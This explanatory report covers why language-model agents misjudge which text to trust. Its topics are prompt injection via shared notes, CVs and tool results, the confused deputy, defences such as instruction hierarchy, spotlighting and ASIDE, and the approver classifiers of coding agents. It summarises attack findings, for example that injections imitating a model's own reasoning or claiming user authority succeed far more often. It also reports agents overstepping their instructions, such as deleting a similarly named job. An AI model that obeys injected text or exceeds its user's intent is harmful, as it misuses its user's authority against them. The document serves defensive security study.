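# Language models as security gatekeepers: why their trust decisions fail and what can replace them

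## What a trust decision is and how hostile text reaches it

A language model is a program that takes text as input and produces a likely continuation. On its own, it can only write text. It becomes an *agent* when ordinary software carries out structured requests that the model writes, such as to open a file or send an email. The software adds each result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. Companies now build agents for programming, office work, customer support and payments.

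An agent reads a lot of text while doing a job, and much of it comes from people other than its user. Some part of the system therefore has to decide which text to trust and which proposed actions to allow. In many products, that part is a language model. Whether it should be is a security question, and answering it starts with how text reaches the model.

### The agent loop

The software around the model is the *harness*. It holds the passwords, keys and permissions; the model has none of its own. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of agent research, divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness, the environment it acts on, and the person or institution that delegates authority. The separation is useful because the parts vary independently. For example, a developer can give broad credentials to a weak model, or no power to act to one that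 reasons well.

Take an office assistant with three tools. It can read meeting notes, search the user's files and send email from the user's account. The user asks it to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own machine, and the office assistant would go through much the same steps:

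1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here it asks for the notes of the last meeting.
3. The harness runs the tool call, using the user's credentials.
4. The harness appends the result (the text of the notes) to the prompt and queries the model again.
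5. The cycle repeats. The notes contain the document's title and Bob's address, so the model asks for a file search and then for an email with the file attached. When it produces a message to the user instead of a tool call, the turn ends.

Step 4 is the one that matters for security. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the whole previous prompt, which lets the server reuse earlier computation. Whatever a tool returned therefore stays in the model's input for the rest of the turn, in the same sequence as the user's request. Items in the initial prompt have a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority). Bolin describes the role as an indication of how much weight the content should have, but the model has to apply that weight itself.

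### Untrusted content and prompt injection

*Untrusted content* is any text in the model's input that someone other than the user or operator could have written. An agent's tools routinely bring it in. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an email inbox is both a resource the agent needs permission to read and a channel through which outsiders can put text in front of the agent. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes an attacker who controls content but not code. The attacker can write a web page, a support ticket, a product description or an email, but cannot touch the harness, the tools or the rules.

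*Prompt injection* is text placed in untrusted content so that the model acts on it as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a line in the CV that asks for approval, and the model approves the candidate.

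The article's title refers to an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. It predicts the next token (a small unit of text) from everything that came before. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. This is an expert's judgement about current models, not a proof, and David C acknowledges that training and marking techniques make attacks harder.

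Now suppose the meeting notes are a shared page, and a stranger with access has added text meant to redirect Bob's document to the stranger's address. The user doesn't know about this text. It enters the model's input at step 4, by the same route as the document's title.

### Two kinds of trust decision

A *trust decision* is a decision that some content may be relied on or obeyed, or that some action may be carried out. It helps to keep these apart, as a content decision and an action decision. The assistant's task contains several of each:

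| Point in the task | Content decision | Action decision |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks for the notes | | May the agent open them? |
| The notes come back | Which title and address to rely on, and whether to obey the stranger's text | |
| The model asks for a file search | | May it search, and in which folders? |
| The file comes back | Is this the document Bob meant, and does its text deserve any obedience? | |
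| The model asks for an email | Is the recipient's address one to rely on? | May this file go to this address? |

The content decision about the notes is hard because the user's request requires the assistant to get the title from them, so it cannot disregard them. The stranger's text also doesn't have to be a command. If a model mistakes it for a correction to Bob's contact details, the model will still send the file to the wrong person even if it refuses every instruction found in notes, because it relied on false information.

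Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, draw a similar line. They split an agent's work into belief (what it takes to be true from its input), intention (the plan it forms) and permission (what the system lets it do). The content decision belongs to belief and the action decision to permission, with the plan carrying any error from one to the other. They propose to allow an action only if trust sufficiently outweighs risk:

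T(B, I) / R(P) ≥ θ

Here T is the trust placed in the belief and the plan, R is the damage the action could do, and θ is a safety margin. The action runs if the ratio is high, goes to a human if it is intermediate, and is blocked if it is low. It seems right that mailing a lunch menu should face a lower bar than mailing a contract. But assigning a value to T is itself a content decision, and the formula doesn't specify which component should make it.

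Either kind of decision can be made by the acting model, an *approver model* (a separate model, or a separate call to the same one, that allows or blocks the agent's actions), a human, or fixed code. By default, the acting model makes the content decision. The loop has no separate step for deciding whether to trust the notes, so the decision is visible only in the recipient of the model's next tool call. Alternatively, a second model or a person could screen the notes before the agent sees them, or fixed code could reject any recipient that came from shared notes.

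For the action decision, the acting model can stop and ask, an approver model can approve or reject the proposed email, the user can click a button, or fixed code can check the address against a list. Real products combine these methods. In Codex, according to Bolin, the harness writes into the prompt a description of the *sandbox* (the limits on which files and networks the agent can reach) and instructions on when to ask the user before running a shell command. The sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, and tools from outside servers must provide their own protection. So software enforces some of what a user would think of as access control, while some depends on a model following written instructions.

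### The confused deputy

This problem existed in computer security long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, and the staff gave it a licence to write in its home directory so that it could save them. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to send its debugging output there. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the billing records were lost.

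Hardy traced the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources". The customer lent it the right to write the customer's files, the staff gave it the right to write in the home directory, and it could not specify which right it was using for which file. The compiler could not refuse all files in other directories, since customers had good reasons to name them, and a list of sensitive files would have needed additions indefinitely. The rules for opening a file had grown to need fourteen logical operators when Hardy last wrote them out. He preferred to use a *capability*, a grant that both names a resource and authorises its use.

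A *confused deputy* is a program that holds legitimate authority and is led by someone without that authority to misuse it. The office assistant closely fits this definition. The user gives its harness credentials that last the whole session and cover any email the user could send. A stranger who edits the notes can change the address the assistant uses, and the call still reaches the mail server with valid credentials. Hardy also observed that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when it received the licence. The same thing happens when a developer gives an email tool to an assistant that previously only summarised notes, even though the model has not changed.

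Researchers differ slightly on what counts as a confused deputy here, and the difference affects the choice of defence. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it by permissions, as a case where the agent may access a resource that the user may not. For example, an employee might ask an agent with administrator rights for everyone's salaries. Under that definition, the defence is to give the agent only the user's rights. That would not protect Bob's document, because the user is allowed to email strangers. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a problem that includes Bob's case: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." A check therefore has to cover who chose the recipient as well as whether the user may write to that address.

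Common developer toolkits leave this check to whoever builds the product. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three restrict which tools or actions an agent has available, but by default none checks the values in a call, such as the account and the amount, against a policy before running it. In a demonstration on a mock payment system, LangChain's normal route executed a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The audit is one researcher's preprint and covers only default behavior. Developers can add approval steps or policy checks, and the audit does not measure how many do.

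An agent's confusion is harder to fix than that of Hardy's compiler. The compiler was confused about one specific thing, and a better system design could remove that confusion. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", arguing that nobody can engineer the confusion out of the model and that designers can only limit its consequences.

### A language model as a reference monitor

If the model is to guard the user's authority, it makes sense to hold it to the standard that security engineers set for guards. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force asked how users with different clearances could safely share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel answered with the *reference monitor*, a component that checks every access by every program against a list of what is authorised. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small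 enough to be completely analysed and tested.

The panel applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the check did not help, because its 200,000–300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Testers had also broken into the system several times, so it did not meet the tampering requirement either.

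A language model can meet the requirement of constant invocation if the harness sends every tool call to an approver model and does not proceed without an answer. If the acting model is instead instructed to ask when something seems risky, the check happens only when that model's output calls for it, and the stranger's text helps shape that output.

Tamper-proofing is more arguable, but a model that has read the notes fails this requirement in any sense that matters. A stranger who edits the notes does not alter the model's weights, the numbers set in training, so the stranger has not literally tampered with the model. However, the assistant's rule, to send the document to the person the user named, sits in the same prompt as the stranger's text, and the decision depends on both. A conventional monitor also has to read the request it is judging, but it keeps its rules where the requester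 cannot write. An approver model that never sees the notes comes closer to meeting the requirement, although it still sees an address that the notes supplied.

Language models do worst on the size requirement. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) explains that "small enough" means capable of proof. Large models have billions of parameters, and nobody has a formal specification of "an email this user would have wanted" to prove anything against. Shi and colleagues argue from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, that no procedure can decide in advance whether an arbitrary agent will stay within its permissions. This proves less than it seems to, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for every possible program, ordinary software included, and engineers still prove particular small programs correct. The lack of a specification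 is the more practical obstacle.

Testing does not fill the gap. Anderson's panel discussed "tiger teams", which tried to show that a system was insecure by breaking into it, and remarked that such attacks can reveal a system's flaws but cannot show that it is secure. Most evidence about language models as guards comes from this kind of test. However, the standard is so severe that the panel thought every commercial system then on sale fell short of it, and an imperfect check can still stop many attacks.

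### The thesis

The claim to be tested is that an attacker can influence a decision made by a component that reads the attacker's text. Influence here means shifting the odds through the choice of words, which is weaker than full control. Fixed code also handles text the attacker chose, but it does not read it in the sense meant here. Code that compares the stranger's address with a list does so in the same way however persuasive the surrounding notes are. Such code can have bugs (Mellafe Zuvic's own policy checker at first let through a payment amount that was not a number), but a programmer can find and fix them.

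In some tests, Mellafe Zuvic held the dangerous action constant and varied only the wording around it. One version asked for the action crudely, while the other presented it as something the user's task required. With the second version, the share of trials in which the model attempted the unauthorised action rose from 28% to 100% for GLM-4.7, from 3% to 46% for Mistral Large and from zero to 57% for Gemma 3 12B. But for Latam-GPT in Spanish it fell from 24% to 4%, possibly because that model struggled with the test format. The tests used 46 to 74 cases per model and counted attempts in a sandbox, not breaches.

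Results also varied widely across the 27 models tested. The task-aligned wording succeeded on average 60% of the time against cheaper models and 19% against flagships, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted the unauthorised action. Gemini's result is the best evidence here against the thesis, or at least against its practical importance. But it comes from a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who sees one attempt fail can write another.

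## Why models misjudge which text to obey

When the office assistant writes its email, its prompt contains the user's request, the meeting notes and the text the stranger added to the notes. The model should follow the request, use the notes as information and ignore the stranger's text. A standard language model has no component that makes these distinctions, so it relies on its training and on any cues from the harness and the text itself.

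### One sequence of tokens

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens and converts each token to a list of numbers, its *embedding*. The word "send" gets the same embedding whether the user typed it or a stranger added it to the notes. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a token's embedding therefore carries no information about its role, so the model has to infer from context whether to carry out a passage or only process it.

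The harness gives the model some context by putting *role markers* around each item. These special tokens label the text as system instructions, a user's message or a tool's result, and a stranger who edits the notes cannot control them. But the model processes the markers as input, along with the rest of the text, and its training determines how they affect the result. They therefore don't enforce a rule the way an operating system does when it refuses every attempt to write to a read-only file.

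Role markers began as a formatting trick, according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). Early users typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts so that the model would answer a question instead of continuing with another question. Developers later replaced these words with formal markers, and then came to rely on them for security.

Developers now train models to give more weight to some roles than to others. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) observes that ordinary training data has the same effect, because in recorded conversations the assistant nearly always follows the system's instructions. Labelling mistakes in the harness are therefore dangerous. If the harness puts a stranger's text under a trusted role, the model has been trained to give that text more weight.

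Even a correct label can lose its effect. Ye and colleagues found that the further into the prompt a piece of text appeared, the less strongly the model's internal state registered it as system instructions. Adding more system markers made no difference. The decline may explain why other researchers had earlier found that system prompts lose priority as they get longer.

### Why the database fix does not carry over

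A parameterised query works because the database fixes the structure of the command first, so the visitor's text can only supply a value. Processors have a similar protection, which marks regions of memory as data they must not execute.

In the National Cyber Security Centre's article of December 2025, David C argues that such fixes work because a database treats instructions and data differently. The engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in a query. Language models lack this distinction, so some risk remains even when training, marking and detection try to add it. An organisation that cannot tolerate that risk may have to do the job without a language model.

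David C also draws a warning from the history of SQL injection. These attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He sees companies now building language models into most applications in the same way.

Early telephone networks sent control tones over the same line as callers' voices, so people who imitated the tones could make free long-distance calls. The companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) compare language models to these early networks. They consider the models worse off, because telephone companies could at least put control tones at frequencies that speech does not use. They would like a separate channel for instructions but saw no straightforward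 way to build one into current models.

### Measuring the separation

How badly do models mix up instructions and data? Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a formal measure. They treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a *probe* *x*, which is a short request unrelated to the task. Put the probe in the data input, then in the instruction input, and compare what comes out:

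sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures how much the two output distributions differ, and E is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that joined its two inputs together would score zero because its output would be the same both times, while one that carried out the probe only when it came as an instruction would score high.

Nobody can compute this directly because it involves every output the model might produce, so the researchers gave each probe a *witness*, a word that should appear if the model carries out the probe and almost never otherwise. For example, the model may be asked to classify the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, while the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the output contains "murder", the model has answered the probe.

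The practical score is calculated only from cases where the witness appears when the probe is in the instruction input. It is the share of those cases in which the witness is absent when the probe is in the data input. A separate utility score is the share of probes in the instruction input that the model carries out, as it should.

The test set, called SEP, has 9,160 items. The researchers tried nine models as they came, then with the best of several prompts that told the model which part was data, and then (for the seven open models) after fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. Some of the results:

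| Model | Separation: plain / prompted / fine-tuned | Utility: plain / prompted / fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% / 95.3% / not tested | 83.3% / 96.6% / not tested |
| Llama-3 8B | 30.8% / 49.8% / 98.4% | 86.0% / 74.0% / 51.6% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% / 92.4% / 95.0% | 36.7% / 15.3% / 30.1% |
| Average of the seven open models | 37.5% / 52.6% / 95.5% | 67.8% / 62.3% / 50.0% |

Larger models did not do better. GPT-4 scored below GPT-3.5 without special prompting, and the larger Gemma model scored below the smaller one. The researchers suggest that small models struggle to do two things at once, while a large model can both classify the sentiment and answer the question about crows. Fine-tuning made nearly all the open models good at separating instructions from data, but it also made them worse at carrying out simple requests.

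The plain scores probably overstate the problem, because the researchers put the data in the user's message and developers train models to respond to users. GPT-4's strong prompted score counts against the general pessimism, though GPT-4 also helped to write the test set, which may have favoured it. Even with the prompt, it carried out hundreds of probes it had been told to treat as data. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current models, but the measure is still useful for stating exactly what the remedies are supposed to improve.

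### Training a model to rank its sources

*Instruction hierarchy* training teaches a model to prefer instructions from some roles over others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, introduced the method and ranked system instructions first, user instructions second and tool results last.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes two kinds of training examples. In the first, the lower-ranking instructions are compatible with the higher-ranking ones. A request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish is split into parts placed at different levels, and the model is trained to write the whole poem. In the second, the instructions conflict, and the model is trained to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking text. The paper treats every instruction in web results as a conflict.

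After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo was 63% better at resisting attempts to extract its system prompt. It also became over 30% more robust to *jailbreaks* (attempts by users to get around a model's safety training), although the training set contained none. However, it sometimes refused harmless requests. Wallace and colleagues note that a model could avoid prompt injection by never following lower-ranking instructions, but it would then be much less useful.

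Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a recent version of OpenAI's training, with developers added between system and user. They state the rule precisely. Start with every possible response and go down the ranking. Let B_{i−1} be the responses that the higher roles still allow, and C_i the responses that satisfy the next role's instructions. Then:

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if the two sets overlap, and B_i = B_{i−1} if they do not

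So the model should honour a lower-ranking instruction whenever that is compatible with everything above it, and ignore it otherwise.

During training, a separate attacker model writes a message that conflicts with a higher-ranking rule, tries it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it. A short program then checks whether the model's response followed the rule. The rules are deliberately easy, such as including a certain word or never revealing a PIN, so that a failure shows the model prioritized the wrong text, not that the task was too hard. Some examples only look like conflicts, and the model fails those if it refuses.

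The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal prompt injection test, robustness rose from 44% to 100%, but on CyberSecEval 2, a public test, it rose only from 88% to 91%. The internal test is a fixed set of attacks, so the perfect score doesn't mean the problem is solved. Human testers who could revise their attempts still succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. General quality also fell slightly, with judges preferring GPT-5-Mini's answers to an older OpenAI model's 71% of the time before the training and 66% after.

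Some researchers want a ranking with more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five, arguing that production systems already have that many, and compares the ranking to the classical security rule that lower levels may not write to higher ones. Code enforces that rule in a classical system, whereas a model is only trained to follow the ranking and does not always do so.

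*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes two separate failures. A model can mistake untrusted content for an active instruction, or it can let that content override a higher-ranking rule. A ranking helps with the second failure only if the model has correctly identified where the text came from.

### Marking the untrusted text

*Spotlighting* is meant to make the origin of text more obvious to the model. The harness alters the untrusted text before adding it to the prompt, and the system instructions explain the alteration and tell the model not to obey any text altered this way. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested three forms. *Delimiting* puts symbols before and after the text. *Datamarking* puts a special character between its words. *Encoding* converts the text to another format, such as base64, which the model must decode as it reads.

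Their tests produced the often-quoted fall in *attack success rate* (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal) from above 50% to below 2%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiting cut the rate by about half. Datamarking cut it to 3.1% for summarising a document and 8% for answering questions about one. Encoding cut it to 0% and 1.8% on the same tasks. But GPT-3.5 Turbo made so many mistakes with encoded text that Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for stronger models such as GPT-4, which handled it well.

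The test was also easy. It used models from 2023 and 1,000 synthetic documents, all containing variations on a single attack that tried to make the model reply with one keyword. If the model wrote a proper summary and also mentioned the keyword, the researchers counted the attack as a failure. They recommend against delimiting because an attacker who learns the symbols can imitate them, and they say they don't clearly understand why spotlighting works.

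Google's work on its Gemini models suggests that marks inserted into untrusted text disrupt certain wordings more than they show the model where the text came from, which differs from the explanation Hines and colleagues had in mind. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google inserted control tokens every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of incoming emails. This made the model less likely to follow injected text, but mainly because it broke up the phrases that trigger obedience into unfamiliar tokens. Google therefore expected the method to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

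More recent measurements are mixed. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, in 156 attack episodes for each defence. A warning in the prompt reduced how often the smaller model obeyed the injected text from 67% to 65%, and the larger one from 86% to 55%. Spotlighting combined with a detector lowered the rates to 12% and 0%, respectively. These are good results, but the attacks did not adapt to the defence, and the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from spotlighting.

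### Building separate inputs

Other researchers have tried to give the model something closer to a parameterised query. *StruQ* (2024) uses a front end to put the request and the data into separate fields. It then takes a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions and trains it to follow only those in the request field. SecAlign, a later method that Aljumaily and colleagues summarise, aims at the same separation through preference training. The training uses pairs of responses, one that does the user's task and one that follows the injected text, and makes the first more likely.

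StruQ only partly resembles a parameterised query, since the model still reads both fields as one sequence. Its developers report that it withstood a wide range of attacks written by people. It improved security against attacks optimised by software but did not stop them. Aljumaily and colleagues also cite a re-evaluation by Jia and others, who found that StruQ and SecAlign fail against attacks designed for them and make the model less useful.

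ASIDE changes the model itself so that it rotates the embeddings of data by 90 degrees and leaves those of instructions alone. The rotation takes the numbers in an embedding two at a time and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). As a result, the model represents "send" in the notes differently from "send" in the user's request, starting at the first layer. Of the approaches covered here, this comes closest to a second channel, and it weakens the claim that a language model must represent instructions and data alike.

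Across several open models, ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over ordinary versions that already had markers and an explanatory prompt. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. ASIDE achieved this without any training on attacks, so there may be room for improvement. But the rotation is still only a signal that the model has to learn to use, and the 28.1% success rate on the second test is a serious weakness.

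All these methods also fall short for the office assistant because they separate the notes from the request, while the user needs the model to separate the stranger's line from the rest of the notes. The stranger's line gets the same marker, field or rotation as the text around it.

### Detecting injections in tool results

A *detector* examines a tool result before the agent acts on it. It can be a small classifier or another call to a language model, and it typically returns a score. If the score is above a threshold, the harness removes the text, warns the agent or stops the task.

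Detectors tend to catch what resembles past attacks. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Language models used as detectors may share this weakness. Ye and colleagues cite a finding by Li and others that models recognise injections by shallow cues such as matching words. Measurements can also hide the problem. Aljumaily and colleagues report that Jia and others found it misleading to judge detectors only by AUC, which averages performance over all thresholds. A product has to pick one threshold, and a detector with a good average may still miss many attacks at a threshold that doesn't block too much harmless text.

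Some detectors check how the data affects the model instead of looking for particular phrases. One method that Zverev and colleagues describe compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the data to detect whether the data introduced a new instruction. Another, MELON, reruns the agent with the user's request masked and compares the tool calls from the two runs. If the agent makes the same call without the request, the data presumably prompted the call.

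Neither seems well suited to the stranger's edit, because a false correction to Bob's address gives no new instruction. The user's own request causes the email, and the stranger has changed only where it goes. With that request masked, the agent would have no reason to email anyone, so MELON would find no matching call.

### How models judge where text comes from

Even if the remedies worked perfectly, the assistant would still have to decide which address to believe. Guo and colleagues' rule uses a ranking to resolve conflicts, but a line that gives an address for Bob doesn't conflict with the user's request to send him the document. A model could therefore follow the rule exactly and still send the document to the stranger.

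Ye and colleagues tested whether language models internally represent where a piece of text came from. They trained simple classifiers, which they call role probes, on the internal states of four open models. The training data was the same web text inside different role markers, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then took text that users had written in 200 real conversations and put it inside the marker for tool results. The classifiers still gave it a 76–88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool output, so the style of the text affected how these models represented its source more than the marker did.

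Style also affected which instructions models followed. In one experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send out a secret file. Ordinary injections succeeded 0–2% of the time, except on one model, where the rate was 26%. Adding text that imitated the model's own reasoning raised the rate to 56–70%. In a related chat experiment, removing the imitated style but keeping the same argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. When the style was imitated, whether the argument was absurd or plausible made little difference (60% and 63% success).

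Claims of authority had a similar effect. Ye and colleagues framed one unauthorised command in 212 ways. Framings that simply stated that the command came from the user made up 24% of the total, but all of the 5% that the classifiers rated most like user text. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent carried out the command 2% of the time in the lowest-rated group of framings and 70% in the highest-rated group.

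Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections by remembering attack patterns rather than by recognising roles. This goes somewhat further than the data, because ordinary injections mostly failed and a simple classifier may not pick up everything a model uses to tell roles apart. The four models they probed are also fairly small by current standards, at 20 to 120 billion parameters. The experiments on style are harder to dismiss, because they measured behaviour directly and included OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which failed in 17–52% of the chat tests. If the conclusion is right, more training on known attacks will also make models less useful, since a model that learns to treat every request to upload a file as a possible attack will obstruct users who want to upload one.

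Relevance to the task can also mislead a model. In Mellafe Zuvic's tests, most models attempted the unauthorised action more often when the wording made it seem part of the user's task. This can happen without an attacker. Zverev and colleagues give the example of a model told to summarise emails and never act on requests in them. A coworker sent a friendly email asking for a confirmation, and the model sent one.

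These experiments mostly measure obedience, and models may be more careful about facts than about commands. But the office assistant has little evidence for checking the line about Bob's address. A person could look at the page's edit history, compare the address with the user's contacts or call Bob, while the assistant's prompt contains only the text of the notes. Unless code attaches a record of who wrote each line, the model must infer from the wording whether the address came from the user's side. A note saying that the address is correct doesn't help, since the stranger could have written that too.

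## How coding agents let a second model approve actions

When a model obeys the wrong text, the harm comes from the tool call that follows, so the harness can prevent it by checking the call first. Users of coding agents used to do this check themselves, approving commands one by one. An approver model can now do it instead, in the *auto mode* of Anthropic's Claude Code and the *Auto-review* feature of OpenAI's Codex.

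Both companies were worried about what users do when they tire of the prompts. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of the prompts, and some switch them off altogether. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users had a rule allowing Codex to run any command beginning with "python". Since a Python script can do almost anything, that rule removes most of the protection.

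### Which actions reach the auto mode classifier

Anthropic calls its approver model the *classifier*. In the March 2026 design, an action passes through up to three tiers:

1. Fixed code allows tools that cannot change anything, such as reading files and searching text. It also applies the user's own rules, for example that the agent may always run a code formatter.
2. Fixed code allows the agent to write and edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those changes through version control.
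3. Everything else goes to the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, file operations elsewhere on the machine, and starting a *subagent* (another agent that takes on part of the job).

Auto mode suspends any user rule on Anthropic's list of rules that let arbitrary code run, such as one that allows every Python command. Otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. Anthropic admits that the list is incomplete.

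The second tier also has exceptions. In the current version, Anthropic has the classifier review edits to protected files, such as files in the version-control folder and shell startup scripts, even if they are inside the project and a user's rule allows the edits. The agent can still write harmful code to an ordinary source file without review. The classifier is supposed to catch this when the agent tries to run the file, because it is instructed to judge what the code would do and not just the command that starts it.

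Those instructions are a fixed template with three parts that users can edit. One lists the repositories, domains and storage that count as trusted, another lists what to block, and the last lists exceptions. Under the template, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier should block this because the job might belong to someone else.

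That case involved no attacker. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for agents that exceed their instructions or misunderstand what a command will affect, because it had real examples of both. The company expects the same check to stop prompt injection, since an action's danger doesn't depend on what caused it. That seems reasonable for a command that deletes a database, but less so for an action that is harmful only because an attacker chose the recipient.

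### What the classifier receives

In the March design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removed the agent's prose and the tools' output.

Anthropic removed the agent's prose so that it could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. For example, an agent trying to delete something may write that the target is definitely its own, and a classifier that reads this may approve the deletion because of that claim. Removing tool results keeps out most text written by strangers. In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction to send the project's secrets to an outside address. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still detect that the user did not ask the agent to send secrets anywhere.

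A tool call can still contain an address or file name that an attacker supplied, and the classifier can't trace its source without the tool results. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a query result or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better resistance to injection.

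Anthropic also tried adding the prose and tool results back, and the classifier did worse on overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and can carry more of the agent's own framing. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things users had plainly requested.

Anthropic has since changed the classifier's input, which now leaves out read-only tool calls and includes CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project. Developers can also attach notes to a tool result for the classifier to read. These additions give the classifier useful context, but CLAUDE.md may come with the repository. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that the classifier ignores auto mode rules in a project's settings files, because a repository could otherwise grant itself permissions. The same reasoning suggests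 some caution about CLAUDE.md, since anyone who can edit it can add text that the classifier will read.

### Two stages with opposite errors

The classifier decides in up to two stages. In the first, the model is told to err towards blocking and outputs a single token, either block or allow. If it allows the action, the harness runs it. Otherwise, the second stage gives the model the same prompt with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage and skip this slower reasoning.

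Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test set | Error measured | After stage one | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage lowers one error and raises the other because it reviews only what the first stage blocked. It can release an action, but it never gets a chance to catch one that stage one allowed. False blocks can therefore only fall and misses can only rise. If m₁ is the miss rate after stage one, and r is the share of correctly blocked actions that stage two releases, the final miss rate is:

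m = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × r

The table implies that r is about 11% for the overeager actions and 4% for the leaks. Stage two releases about 95% of the harmless actions that stage one blocked, so it does distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. Without stage two, auto mode would block about one harmless call in twelve, and many users would presumably turn auto mode off.

The 17% figure is the most informative because it comes from real behaviour, but it is the least precise. If it represents nine misses out of 52, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented.

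Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent without any checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who now review each action carefully.

### The probe and the response to a refusal

Since the classifier doesn't read tool results, Anthropic has a separate detector scan them before they reach the agent. If a result looks like a prompt injection, this *probe* adds a warning to be suspicious of the content and return to the user's request. The probe doesn't remove the suspicious text, so the agent still has to use its own judgement.

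An attacker therefore has to get text past the probe, or persuade the agent despite the warning. The text must then lead the agent to make a tool call that the classifier approves as safe and in line with the user's request. Anthropic argues that this is significantly harder than getting past either layer alone, because the classifier never receives the text that misled the agent.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. A false block usually means only one more attempt. After three consecutive blocks, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again.

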